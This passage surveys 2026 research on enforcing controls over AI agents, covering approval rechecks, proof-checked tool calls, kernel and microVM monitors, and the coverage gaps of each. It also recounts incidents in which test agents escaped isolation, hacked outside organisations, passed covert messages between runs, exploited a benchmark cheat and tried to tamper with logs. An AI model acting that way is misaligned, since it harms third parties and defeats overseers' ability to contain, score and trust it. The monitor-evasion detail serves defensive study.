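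Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that simply checking the amount at the time of payment would work as well for this claim. Their method is more useful when the current facts don't reveal the problem. In another of their examples, a senior underwriter agrees to insure a commercial property after reviewing three exceptions to the company's guidelines, and an inspector then reports a fourth. The agent is still allowed to call the tool that issues the policy, and the underwriter's approval is still on file. Only a record of what the underwriter reviewed shows that the approval didn't cover the fourth exception.

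*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) uses a similar rule for invoices. If a company approves an invoice and then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer authorises the payment.

A monitor needs to check that a single approval meets all the conditions. Santos-Grueiro describes a support ticket for which someone approves a change at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and someone approves the change again but later withdraws that second approval. The first approval is still live and the second is for the current version, so a monitor that checks these two conditions separately will allow the change even though no live approval covers version 8.

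### How the payment can still go wrong

Bhadane and colleagues prove that every irreversible or externally binding action under the controller's authority has a current decision permitting it at dispatch, when the request is sent to the outside service. The proof depends on several assumptions, and the $4,800 payment can go wrong if any of them is false.

Every payment has to go through the controller. If a clerk can also pay claims through the bank's website, the money can go out on the old approval without the controller receiving a request.

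The revised estimate has to reach the log before the controller releases the payment. If the assessor emails it to a colleague who enters it the next morning, the controller finds no change in the log overnight and releases the money. Gu and Zhu's release agent had the same weakness when nobody reported a freeze to the harness.

The read set has to include everything the decision depends on. Suppose the claim consists of a repair estimate and a hire-car bill, but the read set lists only the repair estimate. If the hire-car bill rises by $2,400, the new figure enters the log and the loss reaches $7,200, but the controller does not connect the entry with the allowance. This may be the hardest assumption to check, because someone has to think of every indirect dependency. Bhadane and colleagues recommend treating more facts as relevant when in doubt, although this leads to more reviews.

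Old records must stay unchanged, because if an administrator corrects the estimate by overwriting the original entry, the log contains no later event that would cancel the allowance.

Finally, new log entries have to wait while the controller makes its last check and the payment request is sent. Otherwise, the estimate could arrive in between, and the insurer would pay on a cancelled allowance. Gu and Zhu similarly allow no outside event between admitting an action and its effect.

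Even if all of this holds, the guarantee ends at dispatch. The bank may take hours to complete the transfer, and the estimate can arrive in the meantime. *Matoi* (2026) reports the same limit for a pilot with GitHub, in which the last check came immediately before the request was sent. Revoking permission locally after that could not recall the request.

Closing this remaining gap requires help from the receiving service. *AID-Guard* (2026) requires the service to enforce the approved version or a lock whenever permission depends on data that can change. Santos-Grueiro has the service check the agent's authority and make the change in one indivisible step. If separate services manage the approvals and the data, the approval service issues a single-use reservation that expires, and the data service uses it up as it writes. An insurer can use these methods only if its bank offers an interface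 that supports them.

*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a live run in which one session of a coding agent queued a file change for approval, and another session then saved a newer version of the file. The first session's approval was still valid, so its change overwrote the newer version. In a separate test, a dispatcher that also compared file versions blocked all 160 conflicting overwrites.

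### The 42-case replay

Bhadane and colleagues tested their controller on 42 scripted cases, 27 of which contained a failure. They wrote the cases themselves, including the policies and the order of events, and used scripted proposals instead of a live agent. For comparison, they ran a version that decided on each proposal only once.

| Measure | Decides once | Rechecks the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Later-invalidated approvals identified | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
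| Actions that took effect although the final facts ruled them out | 15 of 23 | 1 of 23 |
| Proposals referred to a person | 5 of 43 | 14 of 43 |
| Failure-free cases held unnecessarily | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

Later events invalidated 15 approvals, and the controller held 14 of the approved actions before dispatch. The other action was valid when it was dispatched but became invalid before it took effect, so the controller could only arrange compensation.

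The first row compares the controller with a version built to miss these approvals, so it doesn't show how the controller would do against a rival that rechecks its policy before paying. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge this and claim no advantage over such a rival. Two of the four researchers, Bhadane and Gupta, give e-mail addresses at runctrl.ai, so they appear to work for a company named after the product.

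The added demand on human attention is easier to believe, although its size in practice is unknown. Referrals nearly tripled, and the one unnecessary hold came from a change in the amount that stayed within the same approval limit. Cancelling an allowance after every change to a case would be worse. In five extra cases full of irrelevant events, that rule caused 74 new decisions, while the selective rule caused none. But the relevant facts had been listed by hand, so the result doesn't show that a company could find them all.

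### A proof that allows for change

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) accounts for changing facts in advance. Before each tool call, the agent must prove that the call will satisfy an agreed contract whatever happens while it runs, as long as the tools and their environment behave as modeled.

In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip. The contract limits spending to €2,000, requires hotels rated at least 7, and allows the passport to go only to the consulate. A program called the Airlock holds the passport and runs the tools. It writes the statement the agent has to prove, checks the proof in Lean, and runs the tool call only if the proof is correct. If the agent wrote the statement, it could choose something easier to prove. Agents have already exploited a Lean submission system by redefining its notation so that a statement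 became trivial.

The agent can still choose its own plan. A fixed limit of €600 a night would keep three nights within the budget, but it would also block a first night at €900 followed by two at €500. Under the contract, the agent can book all three because it can prove at each step that the total stays below €2,000.

While the agent prepares its proof, the Airlock runs control steps, in which it waits, corrects a problem or closes the contract. The proof has to allow for them. Write C for the contract's conditions, v for the information the agent saw, and n for the number of control steps that may pass before the call starts. The agent must prove:

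for every state s that fits v and satisfies C, every state s′ that at most n control steps can produce from s, and every state t that the call can pass through from s′, C holds in t

It must also prove that the model allows at least one outcome from each s′. Otherwise the statement would be true even of a call the model doesn't describe. The proof expires if more than n control steps pass.

Suppose a contract requires a shared bank account to keep at least €500. The account holds €1,500, and the bank lets the other account holder withdraw up to €200 more. If the agent wants to pay €700, the lowest possible balance is:

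1,500 − 200 − 700 = €600

The payment is therefore safe whether the other holder withdraws nothing or the full €200 while the Airlock checks the proof. Under the insurer's method, a withdrawal would cancel the allowance if the balance were in the allowance's read set, but here the agent can go ahead because its proof already covers the withdrawal.

The contract's conditions then hold at every moment from its start until it closes, by induction over the calls and control steps. This requires a sound proof checker, models that include every state the real system can reach, control steps that themselves preserve the conditions, and an Airlock that runs as specified. Ciliberto and colleagues also assume that each operation starts as soon as the previous one ends. Otherwise, the models have to include whatever can happen in the gaps.

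### Keeping the record true

The proof covers the Airlock's records, not the family's actual money. Ciliberto and colleagues, like Gu and Zhu, therefore make two assumptions. Fidelity means that the records correctly describe the world throughout each operation. Adequacy means that the world is safe whenever the records satisfy the contract and describe the world correctly.

A payment ledger shows what fidelity takes. Before the Airlock asks the payment provider to issue an instruction, it reserves the full amount in the ledger. For each instruction j, let rⱼ be the amount reserved, uⱼ the limit the provider has issued and aⱼ the amount charged so far. With a budget of B, the argument is:

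aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ for every j, and Σ rⱼ ≤ B, so Σ aⱼ ≤ B

If the ledger recorded payments only when receipts arrived, it could still show zero spending after the agent had ordered a €1,200 payment, and a second €1,200 payment would seem to fit the €2,000 budget. Reserving the money before ordering the payment prevents this. But the ledger can't stop the provider from adding a €50 fee on top of the limit. The first inequality would then be false, and the family could overspend even though every record complied.

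A contract can be inadequate even when the records are perfect. For example, it might require a flight and a hotel but not require their dates to match. The agent could then satisfy every condition and still leave the family with a useless trip.

### The agent and everyone else

Other actors can break the contract while a call is running. If the bank lets the other account holder withdraw €400 instead of €200, the €700 payment leaves €400 in the account, €100 below the agreed minimum. The agent's proof was correct, but the model did not include the possibility of a €400 withdrawal.

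The agent itself could be such an actor. Suppose it has its own copy of the bank password and withdraws €1,200 while the Airlock is waiting. The Airlock's record then either stays the same and no longer describes the account, or changes and shows a breach that the model didn't allow for. Engineers could add such withdrawals to the model, but then no payment could be proved safe, and the Airlock couldn't even wait safely between calls.

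Ciliberto and colleagues rule this out with complete mediation, enforced through the proof check, and isolation, which here also stops the agent from influencing a call that has already started. Suppose a payment tool reads the amount from a file after the Airlock has checked the proof. Every payment passes through the check, but an agent that can edit the file can still change the amount. Under isolation, the tool receives only the input that the Airlock fixed at the start.

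The argument for safety against every agent compares the same call with and without the agent's processes running. Isolation prevents the agent from changing the world, the records or the tool's internal state during the call, so anything that happens with those processes running could also happen without them. If engineers show that the models and records are right with the agent absent, they have therefore shown it for every agent, including a malicious one. The proof check covers the calls that the agent requests.

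This result covers every agent, but isolation doesn't stop a hotel from cancelling or a bank from overcharging. The model has to include each of these events, or an enforceable commitment has to rule it out. Where nobody can prevent a change, such as a cancelled flight, the contract needs an acceptable way to continue or stop. Isolation also doesn't keep information from the company that runs the language model if the agent sends what it reads to that company's servers.

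The guarantee also does not ensure that the trip will be completed. The agent may fail to find a proof before it expires, and Ciliberto and colleagues leave the question of how often this would happen to future evaluation. If the contract has a deadline, the Airlock will start either the final payment or the termination procedure by then, but the bank may still fail to complete it.

The theorem also covers only one acting agent. Suppose two agents, each behind its own Airlock, use the account with €1,500 in it. Each proves that it can safely pay €700, assuming the other account holder will withdraw at most €200. If both pay, only €100 remains. Ciliberto and colleagues leave agents that share resources to a second paper.

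## Coding agents and which of their actions a check reaches

The travel agent's Airlock runs a handful of tools, and engineers can model what each one does. A coding agent usually has a shell, a tool that can run any program on the machine. Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a bug. The agent asks to run the project's tests, and the harness allows it because running tests is routine. The test program then loads code from across the project, including a script the agent wrote earlier. That code can change files, start other programs or contact a server. The monitor checked only the call to run the tests, which may have had dozens of effects.

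"Run the tests" isn't a transparent action in McCann's sense, so a reliable check has to examine the program's effects as they happen, at a point the program can't bypass.

### Four places for a check

Suppose the tests also upload a file of customer records to an outside server. Whether a monitor can stop the upload depends on the monitor's placement.

| Place of the check | What it can observe | What it misses | What meaning it loses |
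|---|---|---|---|
| At the tool call, inside the harness | The command, its arguments and the conversation | The upload, which happens inside the test program | The purpose of anything the program does later |
| In a network gateway | Requests that the harness sends through it to tool servers | The upload, unless something else blocks direct connections | Most of the conversation that led to the request |
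| In the operating system | Files opened, programs started and connections made, whichever program is responsible | Steps within a program's own memory, and events that nobody set it up to check | Which tool call caused the event, and what the data says |
| Around an isolated machine | Every file change and request that crosses the boundary | Whatever happens inside the machine | The name of the tool and the role of each argument |

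A check in the operating system could stop the upload, but it would detect only that a process had read a file and connected to an address. It would detect much the same events if the tests were sending their results to the company's own dashboard. The check can distinguish the two cases only if somebody has listed the permitted addresses or the sensitive files beforehand.

### How current harnesses layer their checks

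*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses, mostly in copies from July 2026. For Anthropic's Claude Code, it uses a March 2026 snapshot and warns that the product on sale in July may differ.

In that snapshot, Claude Code applied fixed rules first, then used a language model to classify the remaining calls, and finally asked the user. Background agents couldn't ask, so the harness refused any call that needed an answer. OpenAI's Codex had four layers: written rules, hooks that let outside programs block a call, a language model that reviewed requests for approval, and limits enforced by the operating system. If the reviewing model timed out or gave a malformed answer, Codex refused the call. Google's Gemini CLI let the user choose among four modes, from read-only planning to approving everything, and added its own sandbox.

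Six of the eleven harnesses, including OpenCode and Nous Research's Hermes, had no sandbox of their own. OpenCode parsed the syntax of each shell command and asked the user before the agent touched files outside the project. Hermes refused a short list of destructive commands even when the user had turned off all approval prompts, and left isolation to whichever container or remote machine the user ran it on. The developers of Pi, another of the six, defend this choice in its documentation, arguing that a partial sandbox inside the harness "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

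Pi's argument is a reasonable warning about layered checks in general. Rules, classifiers and human reviewers can correct one another's mistakes about a proposed command, but they all rely on the same description of it. If the description is "run the tests", none of them detects the upload. Only the operating-system limits still apply once the program is running.

### ActPlane: rules enforced in the kernel

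Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, put the check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests to open files, start programs or connect to the network. They first studied the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in 64 software projects. Of the 1,361 rules in these files, 45% concerned events that ActPlane can check in the kernel, such as deleting a file or running a command. Another 38% depended on the contents of files, and 17% concerned only how the agent reasons or communicates, which no kernel check can enforce.

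One common rule is to run the tests before committing (saving a version of the code in the project's history). ActPlane can enforce this by blocking any commit unless the test command has succeeded since the source code last changed. The rule covers commits made from a script as well as those the agent requests directly, but it doesn't ensure that the tests check anything useful.

ActPlane follows data between programs by attaching labels to processes, files and network addresses. A program that reads the project's password file acquires that file's label and passes it to any file it writes. A rule can then stop labelled programs from connecting to outside servers. ActPlane doesn't normally remove labels, so in a long session the rules may start blocking harmless work.

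ActPlane's "block" rules refuse an operation before it happens, while its "kill" rules end the program just after it. Killing a program may be enough to keep it from finishing a commit, but preventing an irreversible effect requires a rule that acts beforehand.

### Rules loaded before the agent starts

Turning "run the tests" into an enforceable rule requires knowing which command runs the project's tests. Zheng and colleagues found that 74% of the rules about observable actions needed such facts about the project or the current task. The agent already has many of these facts, so ActPlane lets it write rules for itself and for the agents it starts.

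These rules give less protection than the ones a privileged process loads before the agent starts. Suppose the operator loads a rule against deleting anything in the data folder, and the agent later adds one about tests. If a planted instruction takes over the agent, the agent may write a useless rule about tests or none at all. It can't remove the rule about the data folder, because the kernel rejects any addition that would weaken an inherited rule. Zheng and colleagues therefore claim a safety guarantee only for rules loaded beforehand. They describe the agent's own rules as help for an agent that means to comply but makes mistakes.

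The distinction between the operator's rules and the agent's own depends on when a rule was loaded, and a language model may have drafted either kind. A badly drafted rule loaded early will be just as hard for the agent to change as a good one. Zheng and colleagues also exclude the rule compiler from the trusted base, arguing that its bugs could weaken only the agent's own rules. This is hard to accept, because the operator's rules also pass through a compiler before the agent starts.

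Under its guarantee, ActPlane checks every event delivered to one of its hooks, the points in the kernel where it is attached. Mediation is therefore complete only if the hooks cover every relevant event. A rule that identifies a program by name also doesn't cover another program that does the same job.

### How well ActPlane worked

For their main test, Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from real projects and had a language model write three runs that broke each rule and two that complied. Some violations were direct tool calls, while others happened inside scripts or behind harmless-looking files.

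ActPlane detected 77% of the 114 violations. A language-model filter, a pattern matcher and a system that tracked data between tool calls each detected 34% to 40%, and almost none of the violations hidden behind harmless-looking files. ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant runs, nearly always because a language model had translated the rule too broadly. Rules that were too narrow contributed to the misses. Detection rose to 95% after the language model revised its rules once using evidence from the missed runs. This was measured on the same runs, so the rate for new cases is probably lower.

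The wording of a refusal had a large effect on compliance. The agent complied after 98% of detected violations when ActPlane's refusal included the broken rule and how to comply with it, but after only 31% when the refusal gave no explanation.

In a second test, a language model wrote rules for 361 workplace tasks from the task descriptions alone, and ActPlane loaded them before the agent started. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe operation in 78 of these (74%). In the other 28, the harm was in a chat message or the text of a file, or took place inside another service where ActPlane had no hook. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. The checks added 1.9% to the running time of a recorded agent session, and at most 8.4% to building the Linux kernel, a much heavier job.

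### Kairos: holding effects at the boundary

Some actions can't be judged when the agent proposes them. Suppose a coding agent reads an online guide with instructions to install a program that runs at every commit. Developers often use such programs to check their code, but this one sends the user's private key to an attacker. Refusing every installation would disrupt ordinary work, and allowing this one would leave the attacker's program in the project.

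*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) postpones the decision on whether to allow an action until its effects reach a monitor. The agent runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and the monitor runs outside it. A tool call and a script reach the monitor as the same file operations and network requests, so the agent needs no modification. The monitor can release, refuse or hold an effect.

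When the agent installs the program from the guide, the monitor writes it to a temporary copy of the project, where the agent continues to work and makes a commit. The program runs and tries to send the key, but the written policy blocks the request. If a separate decision-maker, either a person or a language model, then rejects the installation on this evidence, the monitor discards it, and the program never reaches the real project. *What Can Be Enforced?* had shown that a monitor can enforce more if it can stage effects, and Kairos is a working example of such a monitor.

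How the monitor holds an effect depends on its type:

- It stages a file change in the temporary copy.
- It can delay a request that changes something on an outside server, and give the agent a stand-in reply.
- It can't hold a request that fetches information, because the agent needs the real answer, so someone must decide before the request goes out.

If the monitor later refuses a held request, the agent may still act as if the request had succeeded, because the stand-in reply remains in the conversation. Kairos therefore notifies the agent of each refusal.

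Hempel and colleagues claim three guarantees that hold even if the agent is entirely hostile. Every effect that leaves the machine passes through the monitor, none becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and no refused effect becomes visible outside. The guarantees assume that the monitored channels are the only ones, that the host computer and the monitor work correctly, and that the company running the language model doesn't collude with the attacker. The last assumption is needed because Kairos logs traffic to that company but lets it through without a decision.

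Kairos guarantees control over effects, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will release the right ones. The policy releases an effect if its destination and other important values come from trusted sources and its data may go to that destination. It recognises values by matching text, which assumes that the agent doesn't disguise them. The decision-maker can't overrule the policy's refusals, but an attacker may persuade it to release an effect that the policy held.

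### What the Kairos tests measured

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and decision-maker, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. When not under attack, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks, about the same as without Kairos. When the monitor refused every effect it would otherwise have held for a later decision, successful attacks stayed about as rare, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks. The written policy therefore provided most of the protection, and holding effects let the agent complete more tasks.

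On open-ended tasks with GPT-4o, Kairos again stopped nearly all attacks, but the agent completed only 37.1% of tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% reported for an undefended agent. Later steps often needed the result of a step that Kairos had held. When an attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, mostly in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document.

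None of these tests ran at the microVM's boundary. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so Hempel and colleagues connected them to the monitor through an adapter that supplied the name and arguments of every call. At the boundary, the monitor would receive only file operations and requests, and would have to infer their meaning. The results therefore support the monitor's decision method but don't show how much worse it would perform without the names and arguments. Hempel and colleagues did measure the delay the boundary added, which was about two milliseconds per file operation and one per request.

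### guardscope: comparing the record with the kernel's

Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, measured coverage directly. They listed 15 routes from a model's decision to an effect and eight arrangements of controls, including one with no controls. They predicted which routes each arrangement would check, then tested some of these predictions on running systems.

In the tests, a script replayed the same 15 actions through a real harness, without a language model. A sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. The software compared this record with the control's decisions and classified each action as checked, bypassed or prevented by something outside the policy, such as a network block. Before each run, the control had to refuse a forbidden action, so that the researchers wouldn't mistake a control that had failed to start for one with poor coverage.

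| Arrangement | Routes checked on paper | Result for the 15 test actions |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 1 of 15 | Checked only tool calls sent over the network |
| Gateway, with direct connections blocked | 1, and 1 prevented | Also prevented two direct connections |
| The same, with local tool servers behind the gateway | 3, and 1 prevented | Checked all seven tool calls |
| Check inside the harness, with or without a gateway | 5 of 15 | Checked all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions |
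| Check in the kernel (ActPlane) | 13 of 15 | Checked seven of the other eight actions and no tool calls |

The paper's counts exclude routes whose outcome depends on how the operator connects the parts. Five routes bypassed every check above the kernel, including work that continues after the approved call has ended. Adding a gateway to a check inside the harness gave the monitor more information about some calls but brought no new routes under control. Blocking direct connections removed a route that neither the gateway nor the harness check could reach.

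A check in the kernel could in principle reach 13 routes, but ActPlane had no hooks for the tool calls or for one kind of network connection. In this test, ActPlane and a check inside the harness would together have reached 14 of the 15 actions. This is a good reason to combine controls at different levels, although an agent's real work may contain a very different mixture of actions.

The 15 actions tested used only four of the 15 routes, and the verdicts on the other 11 are based on analysis. Pi ran under all eight arrangements, but OpenClaw, the other harness, ran only with the simplest gateway, where its counts matched Pi's. Toyoda and colleagues drew up the list of routes with help from two language models, and there is no proof that it is complete. They measured whether an action reached a check, not whether the check made the right decision.

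### What clean logs cannot show

An operator without a kernel sensor may have only the harness's own log, in which every action has a matching approval. Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026) explain in *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* why an operator can't use such a log to prove that nothing bypassed the check.

Suppose an agent runs the same approved tests on two machines, but on one of them the tests also upload the customer records by a route that the log doesn't cover. The two logs are identical, so any method that uses only the log must give the same verdict on both machines. A longer log doesn't help, because its entries would still be the same with or without the uploads.

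Zhan and colleagues arrived at this point while studying how developers shorten an agent's instructions. One set of instructions for a home camera required the residents' consent before the agent could start the video. If everyone consents in every test, deleting that requirement changes no result, so the tests make it seem unnecessary.

The researchers shortened twelve sets of instructions in this way and then gave four models requests that lacked some required permission or condition. Each model received 108 such requests and caused between 43 and 108 forbidden effects. When every protected action had to pass one trusted check outside the model, the models caused none. Zhan and colleagues say this result applies only to the tested requests and doesn't rule out forbidden effects through routes they didn't observe. They counted effects with a separate program that read the state of the simulated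 home directly, because a tool's report of success is also only a log entry.

The same limit applies to runtimes designed to keep good records. *AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime, Agentao, that developers can embed in their own applications. The runtime separates the model's proposals from the host application's permission to carry them out, asks for confirmation where the rules require it, and records events so that a developer can replay a run. Jin and colleagues say that Agentao "does not provide formal safety guarantees" and claim only that it makes agents easier to govern and inspect. Its records can help an operator find which tool call deleted a file, but they can't rule out that a program deleted another file without going through Agentao.

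### What isolation and an inventory add

If the machine is isolated so that its only network connection runs through the monitor, the tests can't upload the records by another route. The absence of an upload from the monitor's log then becomes good evidence that none occurred. This inference depends on the isolation holding, and isolation failed in several incidents in 2026.

An operator can check the isolation against an inventory of effects. For an agent that maintains a software package, the inventory might list changes to the code, published releases, messages and outgoing data. For each effect, the operator records which credentials allow it, which check it must pass, what blocks other routes to it, and which outside record would show it. PocketFlow's premise of effect exclusivity needs this kind of evidence.

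Suppose the public registry shows 13 releases in a month and the monitor's log shows 12 approvals. Either one release bypassed the monitor or the log is incomplete, and the operator has to find out which. If both list the same 12 releases, no unapproved release reached the registry that month. An unused route around the monitor may still exist, and the registry does not record data sent elsewhere.

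An inventory can omit effects that nobody thought of. A machine that starts with no outside connections blocks many of them, and the operator then has to examine each exception, such as the connection to the company that runs the language model.

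## The 2026 incidents in which isolation did not hold

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly isolated environment reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Days after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic found that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. In September, another OpenAI agent reached the internet during training. Each time, the developer had relied on isolation that did not block every route to the outside.

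### The package service at OpenAI

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work and relied on the environment to contain the agents. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, each run had its own container, and a separate set of controls governed network access. Agents sometimes need to install software, so the containers could reach Artifactory, an internal service that fetched packages.

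The design assumed that this service would give an agent only packages. But the service could connect to the outside and had flaws that OpenAI didn't know about. An agent that could make the service send other requests had an indirect route to the internet. Under Anderson's rule, the service was part of the security apparatus because it had access that the containers lacked, and it needed the same scrutiny as the boundary.

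Agents also used the service to communicate. Many runs shared one set of credentials, so an agent could leave notes for agents in other runs without exploiting any flaw. An inventory that listed the service only as a source of software would have omitted this communication channel.

OpenAI had several chances to discover the problem earlier. On 12 May an agent in a training run left the first message, asking for a file it couldn't reach. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the service, and around that time an internal team saw the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

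The service crashed on 4 July, and responders then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders rebuilt it, removed the shared credentials from new runs and blocked the flaws they had found. Tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and then exploited a flaw that the rebuild hadn't fixed. Containment required closing every route, and the repair had closed only the known ones.

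Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's production systems. They gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, read some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used a stranger's exposed credentials to store files with another company, and took over a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. An unreleased research model did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

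Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's investigators looked into the agents' activity only after an alert on 19 July. They linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July, twelve days after the agents had reached the internet.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour separately. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days of work at OpenAI by two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research. The contractor, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unauthorised channel. Within four hours, the agents found a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make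 the scorer accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI says that the attempts it observed didn't alter the logs its graders and monitors received.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the independent investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The account of the missed signs in May and June therefore rests on OpenAI's own investigation.

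OpenAI's figures also suggest that isolation is most likely to fail when agents can't solve their tasks by permitted methods. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. A test of isolation should therefore include tasks that agents can't solve.

After the incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory from this environment, required virtual machines for high-risk code and added two independent layers of network controls. It now forbids high-risk runs any "direct or transitive" internet access, including access through another service. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and expanded its monitoring. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting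 a concern. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Like the braking rule for a vehicle, this schedule assumes there is still time to prevent harm. An hour would have been enough to interrupt a three-day intrusion, but not to prevent the first disclosure of Hugging Face's internal data, which came three minutes after an agent uploaded the file that caused it.

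### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a practice system. The exercises ran in an outside company's test environment, which was supposed to be closed.

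A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the access to a misconfiguration in the outside company's environment. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) explains that the environment was still connected to the internet. The isolation had therefore failed before the models took their first action.

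Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic suspended all cyber evaluations that day, identified the three incidents by 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. The earliest incident dated from April. The review covered more than 141,000 evaluation runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026).

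In a letter to Anthropic, the office of U.S. Rep. Casar objects that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The dates support this objection, since the search began only after another company's disclosure. The letter also mentions an earlier request for evidence other than transcripts, which was sensible because a review of transcripts can't rule out effects they don't record.

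The false belief about isolation also affected the models' behaviour, and all three acted as if they were still in a simulation. Casar's letter quotes Anthropic's finding that one of them, Claude Mythos 5, recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". A model trained to leave real companies alone may attack one it mistakes for a practice target, so a mistake about the environment can make the model's training fail as well as the sandbox.

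In its August post, Anthropic also mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so no assumption about isolation failed.

According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic planned changes to containment and monitoring, introduced new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. It also planned an independent review with METR. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for such behaviour, including a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution.

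### The September training run at OpenAI

On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* gives no exact date but appears to describe the same incident. According to the article, the model exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way.

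This was far quicker than the twelve days in July, but the alert still came after the agent had reached the internet. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the agent's access to the chatbot led to a leak. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

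OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring. Business Today reports that, in the replay, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In OpenAI's timeline, the first outside connection came about 76 hours before Hugging Face's servers first disclosed internal data, so the replay probably used a later event as the moment of escape. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI built this monitoring after studying the incident, and the next escape may look different.

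### Errors made beforehand and routes found during a run

| Incident | In place before the run | Found by agents during the run | Time until the developer found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A package service that many runs shared, with credentials that let them leave messages | Unknown flaws in the service | 12 days |
| Anthropic's three breaches | A test environment connected to the internet | The open connection | About three months for the earliest |
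| OpenAI's training run | A gap in the internet restrictions | A way through the gap | 15 minutes |

An operator can often find a configuration error before a run, for instance by trying to open an outside connection from the sandbox. That test would probably have exposed the problem in Anthropic's exercises. OpenAI's sandbox would have passed it in July because direct connections were blocked. Finding the indirect route required attacking the package service.

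Published accounts don't settle how to classify the September incident. Business Today calls the cause a misconfiguration. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, describes a gap in the company's internet restrictions. Someone may have entered a setting wrongly, or the restrictions may have worked as designed but not covered this case. Comparing the settings with the design would reveal only the first kind of mistake.

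The incidents show that the no-bypass premise needs evidence, since two companies with large security teams wrongly believed their environments were closed. They don't refute the theorems about PocketFlow, the Petri net or the other verified designs. Those theorems are conditional, and no report claims that the systems involved met their premises. The July evaluations even ran without the reviewing model that OpenAI uses in Codex.

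The incidents also show why evidence from one harness doesn't apply to another. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that Codex's harness and system prompt cut the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its level in the evaluation setup. Tests of Codex would therefore have greatly underestimated the danger in that setup.

### Safety cases for frontier training

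On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

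The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the guidelines, which cover alignment training, containment and monitoring:

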